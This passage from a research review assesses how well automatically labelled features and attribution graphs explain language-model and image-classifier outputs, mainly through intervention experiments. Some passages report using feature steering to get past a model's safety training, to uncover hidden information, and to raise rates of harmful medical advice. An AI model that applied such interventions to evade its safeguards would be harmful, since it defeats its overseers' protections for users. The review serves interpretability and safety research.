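| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace was bound to do best on this test, because it selects phrases by the same quantity the test measures. The results for TEXTER are more informative. For four of the five classifiers, at least a quarter of its top phrases pointed in a direction that lowered the class logit, and for the fifth, most did.

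Random phrases did surprisingly badly, given that they come from a list of phrases that suit the class. The vector for a photograph already favours the predicted class, so perhaps most changes to it make that class less likely. If so, a negative score may indicate a poor direction rather than an irrelevant phrase.

A bigger concern is that the score is a gradient with no activation in it. It measures how the logit would change if the photograph resembled the phrase more, not how much the phrase's concept contributed. Moving the vector towards "black and white stripes" might raise the logit for "zebra" even if a wall hides all of the zebra except its ears, so the stripes would get a high score without having contributed. Yamauchi and colleagues also tried larger steps, both towards each phrase and away from it, and FaithTrace again did best. These tests have the same limitation because they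 use the same directions.

The method can still suggest useful hypotheses about errors. One model misclassified a jay as a little blue heron. The earlier methods returned phrases that fit almost any bird, such as "foraging behavior", while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, which supports the idea that the background caused the error. Replacing the background and checking whether the prediction changes would test this directly.

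### Describing two directions at once

A similar approach works on language models. SAEVerbalizer, the model that Meng and colleagues trained to label a latent from its vector, can also receive two vectors together. They added both to the model's internal vector **h**, with equal weights that sum to the usual strength of 0.2:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \bar{n}\left(0.1\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_1 + 0.1\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_2\right)$$

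The hats mark vectors scaled to length 1, and *n̄* is the average length of the internal vectors at the positions where Meng and colleagues made the change. The model then wrote one label for the pair:

| Label of one latent | Label of the other | Label of both together |
|---|---|---|
| river names and descriptions | overflowing | river overflow |
| love and enthusiasm | coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
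| exhaustion and fatigue | deadlines and timeframes | deadlines and exhaustion |
| firmware updates and security | version numbers | software version numbers |

Meng and colleagues published seven selected examples of such pairs and didn't score the combined labels, so it isn't clear how often the method works. An explanation of an output usually needs more than two features, and they didn't report results for larger sets.

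"Love of coffee" also contains information that the two vectors don't, because it implies that coffee is what someone loves. The sum of the vectors would be the same for a text about a couple in love who meet in a café. The model probably added the relation because it is the most natural way to join the two ideas. Given features for Dallas, Texas and capitals, it might write "the capital of Texas", which would sound right whether or not those features had affected one another.

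Meng and colleagues also reversed the sign of single vectors. One latent's label changed from "lessons" to "lesson plan", and another's changed from "more information" to "how to do something". Subtracting a feature therefore doesn't produce a label for its absence. A program would need another way to mention what a model had ruled out.

### Writing from a graph

Unlike images and blended labels, an attribution graph describes connections between features, so a program that starts from one can use those connections as evidence for writing "first" and "then".

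ADAG produces a labelled diagram but doesn't turn it into text. To keep the diagram readable, Arora and colleagues show only the 50 strongest connections between groups and hide any group left without a connection. The wording of ADAG's short labels varies, which is a bigger problem in prose than in a diagram. For example, one group suppresses the names of states, capitals and other cities in general, but one of its two labels is "not[Phoenix Arizona]". A writer using that label in a paragraph about the Dallas question would have to explain how Arizona relates to Austin.

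A paragraph also needs far fewer groups than the diagram contains. Arora and colleagues tested 25 groups on the Dallas question. For 21 of them, removing that group alone changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points. A writer could reasonably mention only the other four, but the paragraph would then leave out suppression, because all 11 groups with labels that begin with "not" are among the 21. Those 11 groups might have a large effect together.

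Written summaries are most useful when there are too many graphs for people to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of a model completing Wikipedia text, then had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review.

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) lets a user ask questions about a graph, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, meaning cues that only happen to go along with the right answer. Several language-model agents look for an answer by following connections from feature to feature. On the Dallas graph, they might start at "Austin", follow its strongest incoming connection to the Texas features, and go from there to Dallas. They can also test an idea with tools such as steering. Each task has its own written instructions and tools, and the agents need no extra training.

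When agents answer a question, they can put the labels in whatever order suits it, because the answer doesn't have to summarise the whole graph. Ordering by importance suits "What mattered most?", and ordering by position suits "How did the model get from Dallas to Austin?" However, the reader receives only what the agents found along their route. If the agents follow the strongest connection at every step, they may miss many weak ones that matter more in total.

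Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: finding spurious features that a probe relies on, discovering information that a model has learned not to reveal, and getting past a model's safety training by intervening on its features. On each task, it matched or beat specialized methods that don't use the graph.

Researchers can check the results of these tasks, which is an advantage over asking people whether an explanation is convincing. But an agent can find a secret word and still give a wrong account of how the model hides it. Success may also come partly from the agents' general ability or from steering. To test whether the graph helped, researchers could give the same agents a version with shuffled labels or connections and see if they do just as well.

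Even a careful paragraph loses some of a graph's structure. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made by hand, Dallas affected "Austin" both through Texas and directly. A sentence that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin leaves out the direct path, and adding "also directly" doesn't show how strong that path was. Each connection in the graph has a size and a sign, which a text usually reduces to words such as "mainly" and "also". The graph also shows a feature's activity at "Dallas" separately from its activity at the last word of the prompt, and a single mention of "Texas" merges the two.

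A program could reduce these losses by listing, with each sentence, the connections that support it. "Dallas led to Texas" would come with the connections between those groups, and a reader or another program could check that they exist and point the right way. The record in the 2024 pipeline allows this kind of check for labels and positions, but it doesn't include connections, so it can't support the words "first" and "then" in a text written from it.

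## Do interventions bear composed explanations out?

If a composed explanation is right, changing the features it names should change the output as a reader would expect from the labels. On the Dallas prompt, removing the Texas features should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with California features should produce "Sacramento". Removing unrelated features should have little effect on the output.

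A drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence for an explanation unless similar damage elsewhere in the network causes a smaller drop, because almost any serious damage can make the network lose the right answer. Getting the network to answer "Sacramento" is a harder test, since far fewer changes would produce that answer. The original swap from Texas to California passed this test, and researchers have since run similar tests on groups that programs formed and labelled.

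### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B using the groups from probe prompting. They used four kinds of two-step question: the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who painted a picture.

To swap California for Texas, the program runs the prompt about a Californian city. It subtracts twice the recorded contribution of the features in the groups for California, Sacramento and that city. It then adds the features from the matching Texas groups at 20 times their recorded strength. The swap succeeds if "Austin" appears in the next ten tokens.

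If a swap fails at a strength of 20, the program tries other strengths between 0.1 and 20, then searches more finely around the point where the output starts to change sharply. Birardi and Paulo ran the same search on two controls. One uses random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other adds the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, until their total influence matches that of the labelled set.

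| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups, best combination for each pair | Labelled groups, all together | Random features, best of three sets | Equally influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

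The figures in the third column are high because the program had more attempts than the controls. For every pair, it tried seven combinations of the labelled groups, such as the state alone or the state and the capital, and kept the one that worked best. The random control had three attempts and the influence control had one. The fourth column is a fairer comparison with the influence control because both use only one set of features per pair.

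On state capitals, the labelled groups still have a large lead, 43.1% to 4.2%. The lead shrinks to 15.6% against 4.4% on authors and almost disappears on painters. Searching over strengths matters much less than choosing the combination. With the best combination for each pair, the search raised the success rate on state capitals only from 69.8% to 72.8%.

One of the figures for random sets is doubtful, because the paper also reports that single random sets succeeded on 4.6% of state capitals without any search, and the best of three sets with a search can't do worse than that. If 4.6% is correct, three attempts without the search would succeed on at most about 14% of pairs, which is still far below the labelled groups.

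### Do the labels matter, or only the number of attempts?

In a smaller experiment that helps to answer this, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the 49 states other than Texas. They always weakened the original state with the automatic groups and varied only the features they added for Texas.

| Features added for Texas | States redirected to "Austin" | Average number of features added |
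|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| The 200 most influential features | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

A difference of two states is too small to show that the automatic groups work better than the human ones. The human groups produced similar results with about one twenty-fourth as many features, so most of the features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary for this swap.

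The 100 most influential features did badly despite having about twice the total influence of the automatic groups, but they again had only one attempt per state. In an earlier version of the experiment, the program also used the labels to choose among combinations of these influential features, and the top 200 then redirected 82% of the states. So the labels may have helped by showing which features to leave out, or seven attempts may have been better than one.

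The results with shuffled labels support the first explanation. The shuffled labels were tested with the same 22 features as the human groups, and the same seven combinations and search, but never succeeded. The comparison isn't perfect, because the sets chosen using shuffled labels had less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled ones. A better control would be to try seven unlabelled combinations with equal influence.

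### Which step does a swap test?

Suppose a program adds features labelled "Say (Austin)" and the model says "Austin". This supports the label, but it isn't evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Changing only the features for the state is more informative, because the model then has to work out the new state's capital by itself. Changing only the features for the city in the prompt tests the whole chain from city to state to capital.

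Birardi and Paulo report the success rate of each combination at a fixed strength of 20:

| Groups changed | State capitals | Authors | Founders | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only (city, character, product, painting) | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Middle step only (state, book, company, painter) | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Answer only | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Middle step and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
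| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |

The middle-step results are the best evidence here for a two-step account. Changing only the book features gave the right author for 63.3% of pairs, and changing only the state features gave the right capital for 24.1%. Both rates are well above those for random features.

Interventions on the first step succeed much less often. If Dallas features lead to Texas features and then to "Austin", adding the Dallas features should also produce "Austin", but it rarely did. Adding the character features to an otherwise successful set cut the success rate on authors from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that first-step features represent the model's input, while the others represent the output it should produce.

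The first step may still be right despite this. The original city's name is still in the prompt, so later layers can read it again whatever happens to its features. Many swaps also work only at strengths well below 20. But these experiments support the step from the city to the state much less than they support the step from the state to its capital.

Some of the failures are more informative about the labels than the successes, because they suggest details about the features that a reader couldn't have learned from the labels. When the program swapped Microsoft for the company that makes the Oculus headset, the model produced "Rift", the name of the headset, instead of the founder, Palmer Luckey. The features in the company group apparently represented the product. In another case, the program added features labelled "Kansas", and the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas that isn't the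 capital. The group seems to have represented cities in Kansas more than the state itself.

### Strong interventions and ordinary computation

Most successful swaps on labelled groups used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9, which makes it hard to infer how much the features contribute when nobody intervenes. Suppose "Sacramento" trails "Austin" by 6 logits on the Dallas prompt, and California features at ordinary strength would add only 1 to the logit for "Sacramento". If the effect grows in proportion to strength, adding them at seven times that strength would change the answer, even though the state features normally have a small effect.

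The headline figure also includes many swaps that succeeded without changing the logits as intended. A swap should raise the target's logit, lower the original answer's logit, and put the target ahead. At the first token after the prompt, this happened for only 34.9% of the state pairs, even with the best combination for each. In another common pattern, both logits fell, but the target's fell by less. The target can then win mainly because the intervention did more damage to the original answer.

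The results do support testing features in groups. In one set of swaps meant to make the model name Facebook's founder, swapping the full group of 67 features produced "Mark Zuckerberg" in some cases. Swapping only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never did, at any strength tested. This fits Golimblevskaia and colleagues' suggestion that transcoder features work together.

An experiment that only tests whether the original answer disappears can be misleading, because random features often remove it too. With all the groups at a strength of 20, the labelled features removed the original capital in 92.8% of cases, and random features removed it in 83.4%. For the other three kinds of question, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did, for example in 88.1% of cases against 64.4% for authors. If Birardi and Paulo had reported only these rates,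 random features would have looked like the better explanation for those three kinds of question.

### Removing groups of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the groups from ADAG mostly by setting their neurons to zero, which is gentler than the swaps. They didn't compare the groups with random sets of neurons, although the other groups serve as a partial control. On the Dallas question, removing the "Dallas Texas" group caused a drop from 96.5% to 52.7%, while removing most other groups had little effect. This is good evidence that the "Dallas Texas" group matters.

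Among the answers that replaced "Austin", "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Both are consistent with a model that no longer represents the state but still represents the question as one about American geography, and Oklahoma borders Texas. The probability of "Texas" itself rose slightly, to 3.4%. It should have fallen if the group's role were to promote "Texas", as one might assume from its label.

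A question whose answer is Atlanta shows a similar pattern more clearly. The model seems to get this one wrong without any intervention. When unrelated groups such as "Jacksonville Florida" were removed, it gave "Georgia" a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%. Removing "Georgia Savannah" cut "Atlanta" to 5.5% but raised "Georgia" to 75.8%. The group clearly helps the model name the capital. Its label would lead a reader to expect that the model needs it to name the state, but the model still did so without it.

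Removing "State name bias" lowered the probability of "Georgia" to 34.0% and raised that of "Atlanta" to 43.6%, so the model now preferred the right answer. This is more convincing evidence for the label than the loss of a correct answer, because random damage would seldom correct a mistake, and the label describes the kind of mistake that disappeared.

Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a model four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. One group is labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", which a reader would expect to have little to do with Dallas. Removing it lowered the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%, and the most likely output became a formatting symbol. Arora and colleagues describe the group as a broad one for capitals, which fits this result much better than the label does. Anyone who left the group out of an explanation because of its label would have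 omitted one of the most important parts.

### Addition

The same method was much less conclusive on two-digit addition. For 18 + 24, Arora and colleagues removed more than 50 groups one at a time, then doubled each one separately, and the model's most likely answer was always 42.

Some of the smaller changes fit the labels. Removing "correct even operand sums" raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, as one would expect if the group helps the model produce an even number. Removing most other groups left both probabilities close to zero.

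The label "first operand echo" also seems to have the direction wrong. It implies that these neurons make the model repeat the first number, 18. Under interventions that had little effect, the model gave 18 a probability of about 7%. Removing this group raised the probability to 24.4%, and doubling the group lowered it to 0.3%. The group therefore helps prevent the model from repeating 18, at least in this sum.

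The groups may still matter even though removing any one of them didn't change the answer. Earlier work had found that this model adds by combining many rough rules, and if several of them make 42 more likely, the model can lose any one and still be right. Testing such an explanation requires removing several groups together. With 50 groups there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, so researchers would have to use the explanation to choose which combinations to remove, then compare the results with those from removing random combinations of the same size.

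### When the effect contradicts the label

Arora and colleagues' study of harmful medical advice checks labels more directly, because many of the labels imply which way an intervention should change the answers. If a group's label mentions safety or refusal, removing the group should lead to more harmful answers and doubling it should lead to fewer.

They used ADAG to divide the neurons for 150 versions of one prompt into 20 groups. For the original version, they set each group to zero in one test and doubled it in another, generating 50 responses each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each response as harmful or not. Without an intervention, it classified 28% as harmful. The table shows nine of the groups.

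| Label | Effect on harmful answers that the label suggests | Harmful answers with the group at zero | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | Fewer | 88% | 20% |
| cautious medication hedging | Fewer | 54% | 26% |
| cautious medical hedging | Fewer | 48% | 46% |
| medical advice refusal | Fewer | 30% | 46% |
| safety refusal trigger | Fewer | 28% | 66% |
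| medication safety deflection | Fewer | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | More | 56% | 38% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | Unclear | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | Unclear | 0% | 52% |

With 50 responses, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so differences of less than about 18 points from the original 28% could easily be due to chance. Several of the effects are much larger.

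Removing "pills safety redirect" tripled the rate of harmful answers, which fits its label. "Medication safety deflection" means almost the same thing, but removing it eliminated harmful answers. Removing "safety refusal trigger" made no difference, and amplifying it more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. Removing the group labelled as unsafe framing made harmful answers more common, which is also the opposite of what the label suggests.

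The contradiction is especially clear for "medication safety deflection" because other evidence supports its label. Across the 150 prompts, the group contributed more to the output when harmful answers were less common, with a correlation of −0.57. This correlation alone would suggest that the group protects against bad advice, but the intervention on the original prompt suggests the opposite.

One possible explanation is that the group helps the model give any substantive answer, so removing it could prevent good and bad advice alike. The judge counts a response as harmful only if it gives unsafe advice, so a model that changes the subject or asks a question would probably count as safe. Arora and colleagues suspect that "urgent medication reminders", whose removal also gave a rate of 0%, plays a general role of this kind. Reading the responses would help settle this, because the rate alone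 doesn't distinguish careful answers from evasive ones.

Disturbing the model also seems to increase harmful answers, regardless of which group is changed. Of the 40 interventions on the 20 groups, 30 raised the rate of harmful answers. For ten groups, the rate rose both when the group was set to zero and when it was doubled. Either the original rate of 28% was low by chance, or the model's safe behaviour is easy to disrupt. Changing random groups of the same size would show how much of each effect comes from the disturbance itself. Without that comparison, the moderate effects are hard to interpret, but the effects of "pills safety redirect" and "ridiculous-to-introductory" are probably too large to explain this way.

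Intervening on the second of these groups raised the share of harmful answers from 12% to 90%, a larger change than for any other group, though its label doesn't refer to harm. Arora and colleagues trace the group to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. An intervention can identify an important group even if the group's label doesn't help predict what it does.

### Finding the intermediate step

Patel and colleagues tested whether their annotations contain the intermediate step that researchers expect. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with an American state as that step and half with another country. Their method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, people found features for the right state or country that the method had failed to group.

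This shows that the method rarely misses a familiar step, at least when the step has a well-known name. It is weaker evidence that the model used the step, because GPT-5 mini had the prompt and the likely answers when it formed the groups and could have made a small, unimportant group prominent.

The steering results address this concern. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised that probability. The same held for questions the model had originally answered wrongly, and the improvement on those is useful evidence for the same reason as the corrected answer about Atlanta.

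The wrong answers also show that finding the intermediate step isn't enough to explain an output. On some of these questions, the model had an identifiable group for the right place but still named the wrong capital. An explanation such as "the model recognised the state and then recalled its capital" would fit the group, but its second step would be false.

Patel and colleagues plot the effects of steering with one point per question, but don't compare them with the effects of steering with other groups of features. Doubling any group related to capitals might make the correct answer somewhat more likely. A simple check would be to steer with the group for a different state. If adding features for Ohio helps the model answer "Austin" as much as adding features for Texas does, the label "Texas" is too specific.

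### Covering parts of an image and masking neurons

The 2024 pipeline for image classifiers explains an output in a paragraph, so Wojciechowski and colleagues tested it in three experiments that asked people to act on what they had read. In the first, people covered the parts of the image that the explanation gave as reasons, up to half of the image. In the second, they left those parts visible and covered the rest. In the third, they chose up to five neurons from a list that gave each neuron's label, and the researchers switched those neurons off.

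| How often the predicted class changed | Captions | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons covered (higher is better) | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Everything else covered (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Chosen neurons switched off (higher is better) | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The pipeline did best in both experiments, but they compared it with only two other kinds of text. Its explanations are longer and name more places, so people may have covered more of the image in the first experiment and left more of it visible in the second, which would improve its results in both. The classifier is also weak, so covering a random half of an image might often change its prediction. Covering random areas of equal size would show how much of the effect comes from the stated reasons.

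Switching off neurons is a more direct test of the network. Switching off the neurons that people chose with the pipeline's help lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 6 to 7 points for neurons chosen with the other texts. The effect also grew as more of the neurons chosen with the pipeline were switched off, while with the other texts almost all of the effect came from the first neuron.

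But the experiment favours the pipeline here too. The pipeline's paragraphs reuse the labels of the neurons it selected, so a reader can often find the right neuron by matching words. The pipeline selected those neurons because relevance propagation scored them as important, so if someone reads "gusher of water" and switches off the neuron with that label, the prediction may change whether or not the neuron responds to water. The result supports the choice of neurons and shows that the text still identifies them. The researchers could test the labels by giving the same neurons different labels and checking whether people still predict which images will be affected.

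The second experiment comes closest to a test of completeness. If an explanation names everything the classifier needed, the named parts alone should be enough to keep the prediction, but the prediction changed in 66% of cases. White rectangles may account for some of these changes because they make an image unusual, but the result is no evidence that the explanations were complete.

### Testing whether an explanation is complete

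None of the experiments on language models above includes the same kind of test. A researcher could keep the groups that an explanation names, set all the others to neutral values and see if the model still answers "Austin". If it does, the named groups are enough for that prompt. If it doesn't, the explanation is missing something important, even if every group it names passes a removal test.

Removing the features an explanation names can't, on its own, show what the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation names only Texas, and removing the Texas features lowers the probability of "Austin" from 96% to 50%. This result could reflect a single path through Texas, with other features partly replacing the ones removed, or a second path that goes directly from Dallas to "Austin".

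Researchers need to test the connections between groups separately. To check whether Dallas leads to Texas, they have to change the Dallas features and measure the Texas features, as Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. Most of the larger experiments measure only the final output, so an explanation with the right groups in the wrong order could pass many of them.

### Beyond two-step recall

Most of the successful tests use questions about capitals and similar facts, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These questions suit the method unusually well because the intermediate step is a single thing with a familiar name, such as Texas, which researchers can swap for dozens of similar things. Researchers also know the expected answer before they look inside the network. Even among such questions, the success rate falls from 72.8% for capitals to 18.9% for painters, whose first names have many other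 associations.

On tasks without these advantages, the evidence for the labels is weaker, and no single group changed the answer. In the medical study, some groups had large effects in the wrong direction. Composed explanations could still work on harder tasks, but their success on capitals is a poor guide to how well they will work there.

Open-ended text is harder still, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. In one of the Wikipedia graphs that Patel and colleagues singled out as interesting, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model then wrote "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. The continuation fits that reading, but the features could also have been active because "North Fork" is a common name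 for a river. Suppressing the river features and checking whether the model still writes "Fork", and what it writes next, would help distinguish these two explanations.

A planted answer, such as the hidden information in Tan and colleagues' tests, removes some of this uncertainty. But to check an explanation of the mechanism, researchers also need to know part of the mechanism.

Researchers could add a small coloured mark to every training photograph of dentists and confirm that the trained image classifier relies on it. A faithful explanation should mention the mark when it is present and decisive, and stop mentioning it when someone edits it out. The 2024 pipeline might fail this test even with perfect neuron labels, because GPT-4 could leave out the mark as unrelated to dentists.

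## How much of the computation do the labels leave out?

A harder test than removing or swapping features is to replace their real activations with ones a language model predicts from the labels. If the labels described their features completely, the network should keep working.

### Running a layer from its labels

The research group EleutherAI tried this on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active on any one token. The encoder normally calculates the latents' activations. EleutherAI replaced it with a language model that predicted the activations from the text and the latents' labels. In preliminary experiments, this almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

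To find out why, they split the task into recognising the active latents, rejecting the inactive ones, and estimating how strong each activation is. For the first two parts, a language model read 32-token passages and judged from each label whether the latent was active on the last token. It judged all the active latents and 1,000 random inactive ones.

| Reader | Labels written from | Active latents recognised |
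|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strongest activations | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | Strongest activations | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole range of activations | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole range of activations | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given each label's detection score | Whole range of activations | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given each label's fuzzing score | Whole range of activations | 58% |

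The much larger reader scored only two points higher, which suggests that the labels were more of a problem than the reader. Much stronger models are available now, so the experiment would be worth repeating with better labels and better readers.

The reader missed half of the active latents but recognised most of the strongest ones, which affect Gemma's predictions most. When the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of active latents, with their true values, Gemma's predictions were not much further from the original than when they kept all of them. But missing one of the strongest could change the predictions drastically, and in some cases the divergence between the original and altered predictions exceeded 10 nats. If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 10 nats would mean that the altered model gave that word a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

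The inactive latents caused more trouble. The reader correctly rejected about 90% of them, which would be a good result in a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples. In the full dictionary, it leaves

$$(131{,}000 - 50) \times 0.10 \approx 13{,}100$$

latents that the reader wrongly accepts. If the reader also recognises 42% of the 50 active latents, it accepts 21 correctly, so only about one accepted latent in 625 is really active. The next table shows how this changes with better rejection.

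| Inactive latents correctly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Share of accepted latents that are active |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,095 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1,310 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 131 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 13 | 62% |

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers counted only judgements made with more than 99.9% confidence, the reader still marked about 170 latents as active, and these rarely included one that was.

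For the third part, the reader knew which latents were active and rated each one's strength from 0 to 9. The ratings had correlations of 0.16 to 0.21 with the true strengths, so even the best ratings explained only about 4% of the variation. They were even worse at predicting whether an activation was high or low for that latent, with correlations of about 0.1.

Paulo and Belrose, who carried out this work at EleutherAI, still described the attempt in 2026 as having "mostly negative results".

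Explaining an output is easier, because the encoder has already calculated which features are active and how strongly. The labels only have to describe what those features respond to, so the 13,000 false positives never arise. A program can also print each activation next to its label, which makes up for the poor estimates of strength. The failure to recognise active features still matters, though, because an explanation will seem wrong if a reader can't see why one of its labels applies to the text. A program that removes irrelevant-looking labels may also remove a feature that affected the output.

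### Errors and pruned features

Some of the computation is lost in the autoencoder, before anyone writes a label. When EleutherAI tested partial sets of latents, it compared the results with Gemma running on the complete autoencoder, which already makes errors. EleutherAI cites a 2024 estimate by Gao and colleagues that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the model's loss as much as training it with 90% less computation would have.

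Transcoders have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer model, and 21.7% for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a varied set of prompts. They left out prompts that the model got wrong or was very confident about, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher.

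An attribution graph for one prompt corrects these errors by adding fixed error terms, but nobody can trace an error term back to its causes. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph showed features related to refusal but not what had activated them.

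Pruning removes more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues measured this effect on a graph for a prompt about an acronym, using a completeness score that counts removed nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features and prompt tokens, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output:

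$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\, c_t}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here *I<sub>t</sub>* is the influence of node *t* on the output, and *c<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the node's input that doesn't come from error terms. A second, stricter measure is the replacement score, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as counting only the paths from the prompt to the output that pass entirely through features.

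Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through two features to the output, and each node after the token gets 10% of its input from an error term. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With seven steps instead of three, completeness would still be 0.9, but the replacement score would fall to about 0.48. Long chains of reasoning are therefore especially hard to cover in full.

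Cross-layer transcoders score better than per-layer ones partly because they tend to produce shorter paths, which have fewer steps at which an error can enter. On one prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer versions had similar completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

Birardi and Paulo calculated both scores for the Dallas prompt, counting only features that belonged to a labelled group.

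| Groups | Number of groups | Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 8 | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 5 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Even with the automatic groups, almost half of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through something unlabelled, and with the human groups 70% does. The prompt is one of the best understood in the field, and a reader of the finished explanation would have no reason to suspect that so much was missing.

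A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The human groups did almost as well as the automatic ones at making the model answer "Austin", despite having far fewer features. Some of the automatic groups' extra features may be necessary but have little to do with the choice of city. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave such features out of their published diagrams, giving "this is a math problem" as an example, and don't measure how complete those diagrams are.

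Neither score depends on the labels, so swapping the eight groups' names would leave the scores at 0.83 and 0.53. The scores therefore measure the most an explanation could cover if every label were right.

### What the graph takes for granted

A graph can score highly and still leave out the main step, because it treats the model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude continued with "Sally". The graph correctly connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it didn't show how the model found the right word to copy. Attention heads of a well-known type find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

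The graph failed more seriously on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these features were important. They probably work by directing attention to the right option, but the researchers couldn't establish the whole mechanism.

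In principle, features can explain attention as well. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a score that multiplies information from the two positions. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

The activations *a<sub>i</sub>* belong to features at the attending position, and *b<sub>j</sub>* to features at the position it might attend to. The **d** vectors are the features' directions, and *W* contains the head's weights. For "Aunt Sally", a large term might pair a feature for the current word "Aunt" with a feature for "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of terms, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens.

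*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead identifies a few directions that account for a head's attention. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, it finds such directions for categories of things and for "binding", which is how a model keeps track of which items belong together. Binding may be relevant to the multiple-choice question, because the model has to connect "1945" with "B".

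Another approach is to train the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does. On ten attribution graphs, 90% of the attention effects came from about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens, and less than a third as many heads, as in ordinary GPT-2. Explanations become much shorter, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same output differently.

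Birardi and Paulo held attention fixed when they built their graphs but let it change during their swaps. They suggest that this mismatch caused some of the failures. If so, the labels may have described the features correctly, but the graph left out a change in where the model got its information.

The graphs also include only active features, although a feature can matter because something kept it inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. If these features are inactive when they should be active, the model can give a confident false answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A program that starts from a single prompt would need another way to choose among millions of inactive features.

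### A different mechanism with the same output

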